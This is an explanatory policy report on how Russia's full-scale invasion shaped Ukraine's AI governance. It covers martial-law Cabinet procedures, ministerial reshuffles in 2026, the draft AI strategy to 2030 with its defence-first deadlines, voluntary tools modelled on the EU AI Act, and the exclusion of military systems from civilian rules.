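# How Active War Changes a Country's Priorities for Governing Artificial Intelligence

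## Ukraine at war and the bodies that set its AI rules

AI governance is the set of laws, policies, institutions and procedures through which a state guides the development and use of artificial intelligence. It includes a ban on some kinds of facial recognition, a ministry's advice to schools about chatbots, the test a targeting program must pass before an army buys it, and the choice of which office runs that test. Ukraine has had to make these decisions during a full-scale war since Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. In that time, Ukrainian forces have adopted AI to find targets and steer weapons, and the civilian government has built it into public services.

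If a state writes its rules before it lets anyone deploy an AI system, adoption slows, because officials need months to work out what to require and developers need more months to comply. If it deploys first, harms occur before anyone has a duty to prevent them or answer for them. A country at peace can often write the rules first, since waiting mostly delays the benefits, but a country under attack loses soldiers and ground in the meantime. In an interview by Shevchenko (2026), *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*, Roman Kyslyi, the chief AI officer of Ukraine's digital ministry, explained why the country cannot take a cautious approach to developing AI.

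That argument applies to fewer systems than it seems to. War makes delay more harmful for a system that affects the fighting, but hardly more harmful for software that sorts traffic fines. War also makes errors more harmful. A faulty model in a weapon can kill the wrong people, the enemy can get hold of a leaked database, and some of the usual ways of catching mistakes, such as public consultation and elections, stop. So war alone does not settle how fast to go, and the right pace can differ from one use of AI to the next.

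### Drones, jamming and computer vision

The harm from delay is easiest to see with drones. A drone is an uncrewed vehicle. Most drones in this war are small aircraft, though both sides also use boats and ground robots. Often a pilot some kilometres away watches the drone's camera feed and steers by radio. The radio link is vulnerable to jamming, which means broadcasting noise on the link's frequencies strongly enough to drown out the signal at the receiver. The picture breaks up, commands stop arriving, and the drone drifts or crashes. Other jammers block satellite navigation in the same way, so the drone also loses track of its position.

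A computer vision model, a program that picks out objects in images, offers a way around this. Its developers give it thousands of pictures in which people have marked the tanks and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the marks, so they don't have to write down what a tank looks like. For each new frame of video, the model returns a location, a label and a score for how well the pattern fits. Somebody has to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. The model will flag tractors as tanks if that minimum is low and miss tanks under netting if it is high. It also does worse on scenes unlike its training pictures, such as snow when all the pictures came from summer. But it can run on a small computer aboard the drone, so it can keep a target in view after the radio link has failed.

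Each side keeps adapting to the other, building jammers for new frequencies and training its AI on pictures of new camouflage. If approval took two years, the version under review might well be out of use at the front by the end.

### Government by Cabinet resolution

Ukraine's legal means of moving faster begin with martial law. The Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, defines it in its 2015 statute *Про правовий режим воєнного стану* as a special regime for armed aggression or the threat of it. It gives state bodies, the military command and local authorities the powers they need to repel the attack, and it allows temporary limits on constitutional rights. The National Security and Defence Council proposes it, the president decrees it, and parliament must approve the decree, which has to list every right it limits and for how long. President Volodymyr Zelensky issued Decree No. 64/2022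 on the day of the invasion, according to UkraineInvest's *About Martial Law Regime*. Ukrinform's *Martial law imposed in Ukraine* reports that 300 members of parliament voted in favour. The regime lapses at the end of its term, so the president and parliament have had to renew it repeatedly.

In wartime, the statute allows the military command and the military administrations to impose curfews, restrict movement, check documents and regulate the work of telecommunications companies and the media. For each of these measures, it repeats the phrase "in the procedure determined by the Cabinet of Ministers", meaning the government under the prime minister. The Cabinet therefore makes many of the detailed rules that affect rights by resolution, without a separate vote in parliament.

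The Cabinet had also loosened its own procedures before the invasion. *Нормотворча діяльність Кабінету Міністрів України в умовах воєнного стану* (Murtishcheva, 2022), a legal study of Cabinet rule-making under martial law, traces the change to Resolution No. 1454 of 29 December 2021, eight weeks earlier. The shortcuts apply during martial law to drafts on the country's defence capability and on threats to life or health. Other government bodies have six hours to approve such a draft, with no second round of approval. Officials hold no public consultation and may skip the legal review, the anti-corruption review, the digital review and the check against Ukraine's commitments to the European Union. The Cabinet may also depart from its other rules of procedure and skip meetings of the committees where ministries normally reconcile their positions. In the first five days of the invasion, it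 issued acts on border crossings, pensions, notaries, critical imports and defence purchasing.

Murtishcheva concludes that the government had an adequate legal basis for this work. That looks right as a finding about formal powers, but the study only lists rules and acts. It does not count how often officials used the shortcuts or how many mistakes a review would have caught. The important detail for AI is that the exemption depends on the subject of the draft. A resolution on buying drones plainly qualifies, but one on a chatbot for benefit claims should not, unless its sponsor can tie it to defence or to a threat to life.

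For new digital services the Cabinet often uses another device, the "experimental project", a resolution in which it agrees to a ministry's proposal, sets a time limit and approves a procedure for the trial. The Cabinet's *Про реалізацію експериментального проекту щодо рекрутингу громадян України в електронній формі* gives the digital and defence ministries two years to run online military recruitment for citizens aged 18 to 55. A 2026 draft, *Про реалізацію експериментального проекту стосовно здійснення електронного судочинства*, would allow AI processing for some administrative-offence cases for two years, starting only after the Ministry of Justice gives notice that the courts' information system can do the work.

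Despite their name, these experimental projects rest on ordinary law. Article 117 of the constitution makes Cabinet resolutions binding within the Cabinet's powers, in war or peace, and Article 19 limits every state body to the powers that the constitution and statutes give it. An experimental project can therefore change how ministries work, but it cannot by itself override a statute. This limit could affect the court project, because Article 92 allows only statutes to set judicial procedure. Because Cabinet resolutions also bind in peacetime, the end of martial law would not automatically end an experiment. The experiment would run until its own time limit, unless the Cabinet changed that limit.

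Critics object that the government can use the word "experimental" to disguise plain deregulation. EPL, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation, examined one experimental project in *Аналіз Порядку реалізації експериментального проєкту* (2026). The Cabinet had approved the project on 20 March 2026 to speed up regional resilience plans. EPL reported intense public criticism of a further loosening of permits for business and an "indulgence" for builders. The project has nothing to do with AI, but it relies on the same instrument, the experimental project.

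### Who decides what

The main civilian body is the Ministry of Digital Transformation, which also runs Diia, the state's app and portal for public services. In April 2025 the ministry announced that the Cabinet had made it responsible for policy on AI, robotics and semiconductors (*Government expands Ministry of Digital powers*, 2025). Its plan for civilian AI, set out in *Regulation*, is to start with voluntary tools and later adopt a law modelled on the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.

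The same ministry is involved in the arms industry through Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, which funds and tests new equipment and connects its developers with the armed forces. The current digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, listed 116 Brave1 grants, worth more than 963 million hryvnias, among the ministry's results in *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни* (2026), a column on the first hundred days in the job. Some of the grants were for radars and air-to-air missiles. So the ministry that prepares Ukraine's civilian AI rules also takes credit for funding weapons developers, which probably helps it understand the technology but also gives it a reason to keep rules light.

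The Ministry of Defence sets defence policy and buys equipment. The General Staff plans and directs operations. The martial law statute extends its authority into civilian life by having it direct the regional military administrations on defence, public order and the protection of critical infrastructure. Military commanders, from the commander-in-chief down, can issue binding orders on these subjects within the limits of the statute and the decree.

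Parliament passes statutes, approves martial law and appoints ministers. Voters last elected a parliament in 2019, and Ukrainian law forbids elections under martial law. Parliament can still create difficulties for ministers, as it did in 2026.

### The changes of minister in 2026

Mykhailo Fedorov had led the digital ministry for six years when he moved to the Ministry of Defence in January 2026. *Олександр Борняков став тимчасовим очільником Мінцифри* (Zakharova, 2026) reported on 15 January that his deputy, Oleksandr Borniakov, had become acting head of the digital ministry. Most people in the ministry and in politics expected parliament to confirm Borniakov soon, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Кінець епохи Мінцифри?*. But some members campaigned against him, and later against Fedorov too, over particular digital systems and the gambling market, and there were not enough votes to confirm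 him. The ministry, which was in charge of AI policy, had no confirmed minister for six months.

Fedorov's own time at defence was just as short. Zelensky dismissed him on 15 July 2026 (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up*). The next day Serhiy Koretskyi became prime minister (Chiu, 2026, *Ukraine Cabinet Crisis Live*), and parliament made Ferchuk digital minister. Zelensky named Yevhenii Khmara, who had been acting head of the Security Service of Ukraine, as acting defence minister (Savić, 2026, *Zelensky Names SBU's Khmara Acting Defense Chief*). Parliament approved him on 19 August by 312 votes to two, and he still held the post in late November, when Ukrinform covered a ministerial visit to Oslo (2026, *Хмара і Столтенберг обговорили посилення ППО України та підтримку ОПК*). Announcements by Ukraine's "defence minister" between mid-January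 and mid-July 2026 therefore came from Fedorov, whom later reports call a former minister.

The reason for Fedorov's dismissal is disputed. According to China Daily's *Ukraine approves new defense minister* (2026), Zelensky blamed Fedorov's inability to work with the commander of the armed forces, Oleksandr Syrskyi, while Fedorov believed that his overhaul of the defence ministry's purchasing system was a factor. Both explanations could be true, though each man had an interest in his own. Thousands of people protested against the dismissal.

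The reshuffle's effect on policy is less clear. Ferchuk came from the defence ministry, where she had served under Fedorov as deputy minister for digital transformation, so within half a year each ministry had drawn a leader from the other. Three weeks into the job she was keeping the existing deputies and strategy, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's interview *Знала Арахамію ще до війни*. However, Ekonomichna Pravda had argued in July that the digital ministry's power over the rest of the government depended largely on Fedorov's political weight and direct access to the president. Ferchuk started with less of both, and with an irritated parliament. On 6 August its digital committee decided to ask Koretskyi why the appointment had gone ahead without the committee first considering the candidate, according to ForUA's *У Раді поставили під сумнів процедуру призначення міністра цифрової трансформації*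 (2026).

### The main dates

Civilian AI policy was planned over years, although ministries may have had six hours to clear a defence draft. The ministry's timeline in *Regulation* allots 2023 to 2026 to developing a Ukrainian counterpart to the EU AI Act.

- December 2020: the Cabinet approves the Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine.
- 24 February 2022: Russia launches its full-scale invasion and Ukraine imposes martial law.
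- 6 October 2023: the digital ministry presents a roadmap for regulating AI.
- 25 June 2024: the ministry presents its White Paper on AI regulation.
- April 2025: the ministry announces its new responsibility for AI policy.
- 31 October 2025: the ministry announces that Ukraine has joined the European AI Board, where EU member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act.
- January 2026: Fedorov moves from the digital ministry to defence.
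- 2026: the government produces a draft AI strategy, and work on an AI law begins.
- July 2026: Fedorov leaves the government, Ferchuk takes over the digital ministry and Khmara becomes acting defence minister.

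## What Ukraine's AI strategy puts first

The Ukrainian government ranks its aims for AI most fully in a draft strategy that runs to 2030, the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*. The ministry opened the draft for comment on 30 March 2026 with an announcement, *The Path to AI Development by 2030* (2026). An organisation called Digital Nation drafted the strategy with the ministry, and Estonian, British, EU and French donors supported the project. The accompanying *Operational plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028* sets a deadline for each measure and a result that counts as completing it.

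The ministry then revised both texts: *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року* and *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026). According to its consultation report, it held a second round of comment from 15 to 30 June. In July, dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations* reported that the Cabinet was preparing to approve them. It is unclear whether the Cabinet has since done so. Without its approval, the deadlines are proposals that other ministries have no duty to meet.

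The June plan has 63 measures, covering subjects from school curricula to power stations. Because the list is so long, the deadlines and the changes between drafts are better evidence of priorities than the stated goals.

### The three stages

In the March draft, the ministry called its approach "adoption-first", meaning that it puts practical use and learning by doing ahead of long planning cycles. It plans adoption in three stages.

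The ministry puts defence first, as the "catalyst", because the need is critical and the war has already concentrated resources there. The work covers uncrewed vehicles, geospatial intelligence (the analysis of satellite and aerial imagery), cybersecurity and logistics. The ministry also expects it to produce skills, computing capacity and data practices that civilian users will need later. In the second stage, the state brings AI into government offices, education, science, health care, energy and agriculture, and acts as the main customer to give developers a market. In the third stage, Ukrainian companies export AI services and the country fully joins the European digital market. Regulation has a separate timetable, with voluntary instruments until 2028 and binding law on the EU model after that.

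Neither draft dates the stages, and the operational plans do not follow their order. Under the June plan, 20 public services should be running with AI by December 2027, a year before a planned decision-support system reaches military commanders. An open Ukrainian language model is due in December 2026, the same month as the first big defence projects. The stages are therefore more a view about where money and attention should go first, and a prediction that the rest of the country will benefit, than a schedule.

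### The risk of not deploying

The March draft of Ukraine's AI strategy argues for wide adoption by comparing risks. It acknowledges that AI can bring misuse, system failures, uneven uptake and short-term disruption to jobs, but argues that too much effort to avoid these risks would limit the benefits. It describes failure to deploy AI widely as "the significant strategic risk" for Ukraine, because the country could lose competitiveness in reconstruction, fall further behind similar countries in productivity, weaken its security and lag in technologies of high value to society. The draft concludes that the state should manage the risks of AI rather than avoid them.

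The strategy's case for deploying AI has some merit. Russia is investing in AI too, so holding back can also lead to deaths, and some failures only show up in use. But the strategy does not estimate the harm from deploying or from not deploying. It describes the harm from not deploying as a loss to the whole nation and the harm from deploying mostly as operational trouble, which makes the first look larger. Of the four losses it lists, only weaker security clearly depends on the war. A government at peace could make the same argument about competitiveness and productivity.

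The ministry's own figures also give reason to doubt that caution is holding back adoption. Only 4.6% of Ukrainian enterprises reported using any AI in 2025, although they had no AI law to comply with. The March draft lists the barriers for small and medium-sized firms as the cost of computing and licences, limited awareness, and uncertainty about what EU rules will later require. Earlier rules would reduce that uncertainty. In the June redraft, the ministry acknowledges that nobody can certify high-risk AI systems without national standards, and that this also keeps such systems out of public procurement. Yet the accompanying plan postpones the first ten standards from December 2027 to December 2028, which delays the adoption of these systems as well.

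Ukraine aims for 75% of enterprises with more than ten employees to use AI by 2030. The drafts cite an EU benchmark that is also 75%, but the EU counts firms that use cloud services, big data or AI, so Ukraine's target is much harder to meet. One table in each draft gives the target as 75 enterprises instead of 75%.

The ministry expanded its list of risks between March and June, adding opaque systems, biased data and models, discrimination, mistaken automated decisions, cyber threats and disproportionate effects on particular groups. It dropped the "adoption-first" label and now presents the danger of not deploying as one challenge among several. But it also removed its indicator of whether the risks were being managed, a March proposal that at least 70% of high-risk systems undergo a formal risk assessment by 2028, and all of them by 2030. One innocent explanation is that officials cannot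 count high-risk systems before they decide which systems qualify, and the June plan leaves that classification until December 2028. The ministry also dropped a promised set of principles for responding to serious AI errors, which is strange for a policy of learning by doing because ministries need a record of failures to learn from them.

Both lists leave out some of the gravest risks in the top-priority sector, such as that a targeting system could mistake civilians for soldiers or that commanders could trust a machine's recommendation too readily. Surveillance appears only as a fear among survey respondents. The March drafters did expect Ukraine to turn its experience of autonomous warfare into legal and ethical frameworks that respect international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), but they presented this mainly as a chance to shape global standards.

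### Whether military skills carry over

The three stages make sense only if what developers learn in defence later helps civilian users. The strategy includes no example of a civilian body taking over a military AI system, and its most relevant evidence suggests a mismatch.

The June redraft cites a 2024 study by the ministry and the Ukrainian association AI House, which found 243 AI companies and about 6,100 specialists in the country in 2023. The ministry says most of these specialists work in computer vision and applications close to defence. They have limited experience with large language models, with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision), and with running and monitoring models after release. The second stage needs these skills because the ministry wants an "agentic state" in which AI agents help to deliver public services. To fill the gap,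 the ministry calls for programmes to broaden the skills of computer vision specialists.

Some of the military experience should still be useful in civilian work. Hospitals can use image recognition on scans and farmers can use it on crops, and any developer benefits from practice in labelling data and correcting models quickly. Low uptake among businesses is only weak evidence against this spillover, because uptake measures how many firms use AI, not how many people can build it, and skills take time to spread. But a specialist who works on drones is not available to a hospital, so in the short run defence could hurt civilian projects as easily as help them.

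The plan also leaves the formal route from military to civilian use until late. The defence ministry is to open a secure platform for military data and a code repository for vetted developers by December 2027. The licensing system for selling defence developments on civilian markets is due a year later. The public services planned for 2027 will therefore have to rely mainly on the state's existing digital infrastructure, such as its registries and Trembita, the system state bodies use to exchange data.

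### The order of the deadlines

The June plan contains 63 measures, including 14 defence measures. More than a third of the defence measures (5 of 14) are due by the end of 2026, compared with a seventh of the rest (7 of 49). The earliest deadline, September 2026, is for appointing chief AI officers in the defence and security bodies that hold data.

| Measure | March plan | June plan |
|---|---|---|
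| Chief AI officers in defence and security bodies | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Defence AI Factory | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Defence AI funding programme | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Draft AI law sent to the Cabinet | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Security assessment for datasets | Not included | December 2026 |
| Ethics and law working group for defence AI | December 2027 | December 2027 |
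| Bill on a digital regulator | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| Ten national AI standards | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| Internal AI plans in all ministries | June 2027 | December 2028 |
| Classification of AI systems by risk | Not included | December 2028 |

The Defence AI Factory is a planned platform on which the state, the armed forces and private companies would coordinate their development work. An accompanying Defence Data Coordination Centre would exchange data securely within Ukraine and with other countries. In March the ministry hoped that shared platforms would speed up accreditation, the official approval of a product for use. The Defence AI Factory is separate from the civilian AI Factory, a computing complex for training and running models. Tech.eu's *Ukraine launches AI Factory and national LLM to secure digital sovereignty* (2025) covered the civilian project in August 2025.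 Under the June plan, the civilian complex should be working by December 2028.

The ethics and law working group, which will write recommendations on responsible use, is due a year after the Defence AI Factory. Commanders and operators should receive training in ethical use by the same date. The group should exist a year before the new decision-support system reaches senior commanders, but companies could spend all of 2027 building systems through the Factory before the group has advised on anything. Ukrainian forces already use AI in combat. The AI law will not cover purely military systems if it follows the EU AI Act, which excludes them.

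The safeguards with early deadlines mostly protect the state against the enemy and against power or network failures. By December 2026, officials are to classify datasets by sensitivity, require a security assessment before state AI projects begin, and list which kinds of AI systems must be able to work offline. The ministry plans safeguards for the people affected by AI a year later, in December 2027. These are a public page on the algorithms used in state services and voluntary assessments of how an AI system affects human rights. The order shows which risks the ministry considers urgent, and it is defensible in a war, since a leaked dataset could get soldiers killed within days.

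Between March and June, the ministry left unchanged every defence deadline that appears in both plans. It postponed the regulator bill and the standards by a year each, and ministries' internal plans for using AI by 18 months. The delays therefore affected civilian adoption as well as civilian regulation.

### Delivery and money

It is unclear whether the Defence AI Factory or the defence funding programme had started by early December 2026, though both had until the end of the month. Before the strategy, while Fedorov was defence minister, the Cabinet adopted a resolution that lets companies train AI for drones on real photographs and video from the front, as UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data* reported. The companies train their AI on a platform that gives them no access to sensitive databases.

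On the civilian side, the ministry had already launched a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies test products before the full rules apply. According to the March draft, the sandbox has 20 projects, and 14 companies have signed a voluntary code of conduct. Both ministries have pursued their priorities without an approved strategy.

The strategy has no separate budget. Ministries would pay for their measures out of existing allocations and any other lawful source, according to dev.ua. The plan gives no figure for the defence funding programme but schedules it two years before new grants for AI start-ups, which are due in December 2028. Without reserved money, much will depend on which ministries have funds to spare, and in wartime the defence ministry is probably better able to fund its measures than the education ministry.

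It will also be hard to tell whether the strategy made a difference to defence. The ministry wants more defence AI projects, more trained specialists and a shorter wait between a military need and a working system, but it has no baseline figure for any of them.

### What changed since the 2020 Concept

The Cabinet approved the pre-war Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in 2020 and gave the digital ministry three months to write a plan for it, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence development plan until 2030*. To justify the Concept, the government cited the growth of an industry that already had almost 150 AI suppliers. In the March draft, the ministry credits the Concept with setting principles of ethical use, choosing priorities for government and the economy, and improving digital literacy. But it considers the Concept exhausted because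 the technology has advanced, the security situation has changed, and Ukraine now has to match newer international standards.

OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after the invasion, so simply comparing 2020 with 2026 mixes the effects of the war with those of generative AI. The content of the measures helps to separate them. The war explains why defence is the first stage, as well as the offline requirement and the ministry's intention to adapt its risk classification to martial law. It also explains the measures on electricity and protected data centres, since Russian attacks turned Ukraine from an exporter of power into a country with regular shortages.

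Much of the strategy's civilian half is a response to generative AI, including the agentic state, the Ukrainian language model and the text collections for training it. The planned AI law stems from the EU AI Act of 2024 and from the commitment to European integration that Ukraine wrote into its constitution in 2019. Some measures have more than one cause. The ministry wants a Ukrainian language model, for example, because foreign models are less accurate in Ukrainian and because it regards language models as part of the information conflict with Russia.

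Ukraine's official interest in military AI began before the full-scale invasion. The Institute of Artificial Intelligence Problems' draft strategy, *Національна стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні 2021-2030* (2021), includes drones and the Russian Federation in its short list of abbreviations. Russia had by then been fighting Ukraine in the Donbas since 2014. Digital Watch's *National Strategy for the Development of AI in Ukraine for 2021-2030* describes the draft as covering research, the economy, society and national security. The draft's title page leaves blank the date and number of the presidential decree that would approve it. By 2026, defence had gone from one subject among several to the first stage of Ukraine's AI strategy.

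## Civilian AI law that follows the EU, with defence left out

The Ukrainian government wants its civilian AI law to match the EU AI Act, so European legislators have already written most of its requirements. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024. It imposes stricter duties the more harm a system could do in a particular use.

### Four levels of risk

The Act bans a few uses of AI. For example, nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

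High-risk systems are legal, but most of the Act's duties concern them. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and border control. Before selling such a system, its developer (the "provider") must assess the risks, check that the training data suit the purpose, write technical documentation, and build in event logs and a way for people to override the system. The organisation that uses it (the "deployer") must assign trained people to oversee it.

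The main duty for chatbots and deepfakes is disclosure, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or a fabricated image. Hardly any duties apply to most other software, such as spam filters. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. The largest fines, for banned practices, reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

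The level depends on the use, so the same program can fall under different levels. The law sets almost no requirements for a model that finds people in photographs when it is used on a holiday album, but many when it is used in border control.

### Why a country at war wants the same rules

Ukraine applied for EU membership four days after the invasion and became a candidate in June 2022. The AI Act will apply directly in Ukraine from the day it joins, but EU officials asked Ukraine to write it into national law earlier. They did so at a meeting with Ukraine and Moldova in April 2024, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024). They also asked Ukraine to have a supervisory body with some experience in place before accession, and ruled out relying on the Council of Europe's AI convention instead of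 the Act. They set no dates for individual provisions, so Ukraine has chosen its own timing.

The ministry also wants access to the EU market. The Act covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever it is based. The White Paper cites a survey of 219 AI companies working in Ukraine, of which 125 had their headquarters abroad and 34 helped to build AI for other companies' products. A European client that builds a supplier's component into its own product takes a legal risk if the component breaks the rules. The ministry therefore decided against a separate approach like Britain's or Japan's, since both countries have larger home markets and no accession commitments.

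The trade argument is a better reason to prepare companies than to pass a law. Ukrainian exporters must meet the EU Act whether or not Ukraine copies it. A national law would mainly add duties for the companies and ministries that serve people in Ukraine, so the reason to pass one has to be that it protects those people. The ministry makes that case with examples such as automated decisions to refuse someone a job, a loan or state aid, which are no less harmful during a war. In a Kantar survey that the ministry cites, 45% of Ukrainians wanted an AI law, 14% opposed one and 41% were undecided.

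The European Commission seems satisfied with Ukraine's general direction. The digital ministry announced in *Наближаємося до цифрового простору ЄС* that the Commission had given Ukraine four out of five for the digital chapter of the accession talks, the highest score since the country applied. But the chapter covers much more than AI, so the score is weak evidence about AI law.

### Voluntary tools first, a law later

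The ministry set out its approach in the October 2023 roadmap and developed it in the June 2024 White Paper. The voluntary stage would last two to three years while officials learned how to supervise AI. A law would follow, with some provisions taking effect later than others.

Some of the reasons for waiting were unrelated to the war. AI was new and changing quickly, few Ukrainian lawyers or officials had experience of regulating it, and the ministry preferred to "learn from other people's mistakes". The war mattered most because it made a regulator harder to fund. The ministry argued that a law would achieve little without a regulator, because court cases are too slow to stop a system that repeats the same violation for one person after another. A regulator needs money, specialists and its own statute. The British government had set aside £10 million just to strengthen its existing regulators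 for AI, and the ministry thought Ukraine could not afford even a proportionate sum in wartime.

This is a good argument against bringing in the whole Act at once, but a less convincing one against having any binding AI rules. The EU itself began with the bans, which applied from February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. Most companies could comply with a ban on scraping facial images without changing anything, and the parliamentary Ombudsman, who already handles data protection, could have taken complaints. The ministry admitted that recommendations were no substitute for binding rules but wrote that it had no better tool for the time being. Ordinary law, including the data protection law, applied in the meantime.

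### What the voluntary tools have done

The regulatory sandbox is the most substantial of the tools. Companies submit products that use AI or blockchain, and state officials and outside experts check them for safety, legal compliance and intellectual property problems before release. The Innovation Development Fund runs the scheme for the ministry, according to *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, a lawyers' overview by Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026). The ministry planned to favour products with a medium or high impact on human rights, along with start-ups and smaller firms.

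SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026) reported in June that the sandbox received 90 applications in its first year and that 23 experts audited 15 AI products. This work is useful preparation, because the EU Act obliges member states to provide sandboxes and a future regulator will need staff who have examined real products. It does less to protect the public, because companies that volunteer for an audit are probably not the ones most likely to break the rules. The figures also don't show how many faults the experts found or the developers fixed.

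Fourteen companies signed the voluntary code of conduct from December 2024, including the writing assistant Grammarly, the software firms MacPaw and SoftServe, and the taxi app Uklon. They promise to follow principles such as transparency and fairness, to manage risks and to report on how well they keep to the code. A company that breaks its promise risks only its reputation. The signatories are a small part of Ukraine's more than 200 AI companies, but they include some of the best known.

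The third tool, HUDERIA, is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Suppose an office wants a program to rank benefit claims. Its staff would first establish what the program decides, who depends on it and what has gone wrong with similar systems. They would then consult the people affected, such as claimants with disabilities, and rate each possible harm by how severe and likely it is, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to undo. Finally, they would plan how to reduce the harms, and they would repeat the assessment when the program or its use changed.

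In Ukraine, HUDERIA is still at an early stage. The Ministry of Digital Transformation has held a series of workshops on it, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. In both drafts of the AI strategy, the ministry lists the use of HUDERIA in various public bodies among its achievements but doesn't say how many assessments have been completed. The ministry also plans to offer the method to companies for their products, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI*.

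The ministry has published 11 sets of recommendations for users such as teachers, journalists and lawyers. The results it announced in June 2026 did not include two other promised tools. One was a label on which developers would disclose how they trained a system and what it can decide. The other was a platform for giving legal advice to companies that the sandbox could not take.

The White Paper also proposed that two Ukrainian organisations, Digital Security Lab and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, filter users' complaints about rights violations on foreign companies' AI platforms and pass the valid ones to the platforms for priority treatment. The ministry estimated that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google could cover about 84% of possible violations, but that figure is the four companies' share of the market for generative AI models and platforms.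 Violations need not be proportional to market share, and many of the most serious ones could come from systems outside that market, such as face recognition or a ministry's own software.

### The bill and the missing regulator

The ministry originally proposed to start drafting the law as soon as the EU had adopted its Act, but the working group on the bill first met in June 2026, about two years after the adoption. The group has more than 100 members from government bodies, parliament, civil society and the expert community. SUD.UA reports that it sits under a parliamentary committee, while dev.ua calls it a joint group and reports that it met at the ministry. The ministry promised a law "during 2026", and its operational plan sets December as the deadline for sending a draft to the Cabinet.

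In early August the group still had to write the draft, according to ZN.UA's *Чому війна змушує Україну розробляти власний закон про ШІ* (2026). It is unclear whether the group had finished by early December. Even if the draft was finished on time, the Cabinet would still have to approve it, and parliament would have to debate and pass it.

Documents from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation give different dates for binding AI rules. In one chapter of the March draft strategy, voluntary tools last until 2027 and full alignment with EU law follows by 2030. In another, the voluntary phase runs until 2028, and enforcement begins between 2028 and 2030 with the AI law and a new Unified Digital Regulator. These dates could be compatible if parliament passes the law in 2027 and delays most of the law's duties. But the June plan schedules the bill on the regulator for June 2028, so an AI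 law passed in 2027 would have no regulator for at least several months.

The regulator would supervise the market for AI systems, monitor the safety of algorithms and represent Ukraine in EU regulatory bodies. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation prefers to give these powers to an existing or converted institution, which would be cheaper than building a new one. In the later draft of the strategy, it acknowledges that the state has yet to choose the body, find the money for it and ensure it meets EU standards of independence. The ministry would be an awkward choice because it promotes AI and funds weapons developers through Brave1. Its web page on adapting to EU law, *AI regulation*, lists the Ombudsman's office and the communications regulator among the bodies involved. Either would have weaker ties to the industry, but both would need technical staff.

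The EU has meanwhile amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties, as Ekonomichna Pravda's *Щось пішло не так* reported. It did so through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for listed uses such as hiring and border control now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The amendment also bans apps that make fake nude images.

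The delay narrows the gap between EU and Ukrainian enforcement. Under the old timetable, European companies would have had to meet the high-risk rules while the Ukrainian working group was still getting started. If Ukraine keeps to its plan, the EU and Ukraine could now begin enforcing these rules within about a year of each other. Ukrainian exporters also gain 16 months to prepare for the rules on the listed uses. But Ukraine's drafters have to copy a text that the EU has just changed. Before the amendment passed, Kozhukhar and Petrenko had named uncertainty about the Act as one reason for the ministry's gradual approach. The delay does not affect the bans that the EU already enforces, and Ukraine has no equivalent bans yet.

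The Council of Europe is likely to help with money and advice. On 18 November 2026 its Committee of Ministers approved a 2027–2030 action plan for Ukraine, "Democratic Security for Ukraine", with an estimated budget of €70 million, according to Укрінформ's *Рада Європи схвалила план дій для України на 2027-2030 роки* (2026). In *ШІ вперше став офіційним пріоритетом Плану дій Ради Європи*, the digital ministry announced that AI was an official priority of such a plan for the first time. h.ua's *Рада Європи затвердила План дій для України на 2027–2030 роки* (2026) lists the plan's four main headings as human rights, social inclusion, democratic institutions and independent justice, so the budget must also cover courts, elections and the protection of minorities. The plan can pay for training and legal advice, but it places no obligations on anyone who builds or uses AI.

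The Council of Europe's AI convention could create binding duties earlier than the national law. Ukraine became its sixteenth signatory on 15 May 2025 (Council of Europe, 2025). Parties must ensure that public authorities using AI respect human rights, privacy and non-discrimination, and must provide remedies when they do not. The convention binds Ukraine only if the Verkhovna Rada ratifies it, and in June 2026 the ministry was still presenting the signature as the achievement.

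### How the defence exclusion works

None of these civilian rules cover the armed forces. In his foreword to the White Paper, Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, wrote that "the defence sector remains unregulated" and that Ukraine should not limit AI products which help to fight the enemy. The main text repeats that the ministry "in no way" intends to propose rules for AI in defence. The ministry argues that such rules would only put Ukraine at a disadvantage, because Russia would not adopt similar limits. Responsible military use would need an international convention with a way to check that states comply.

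Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far as" someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. EU governments did not want to give the EU authority over their armies, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's preamble also describes public international law as the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

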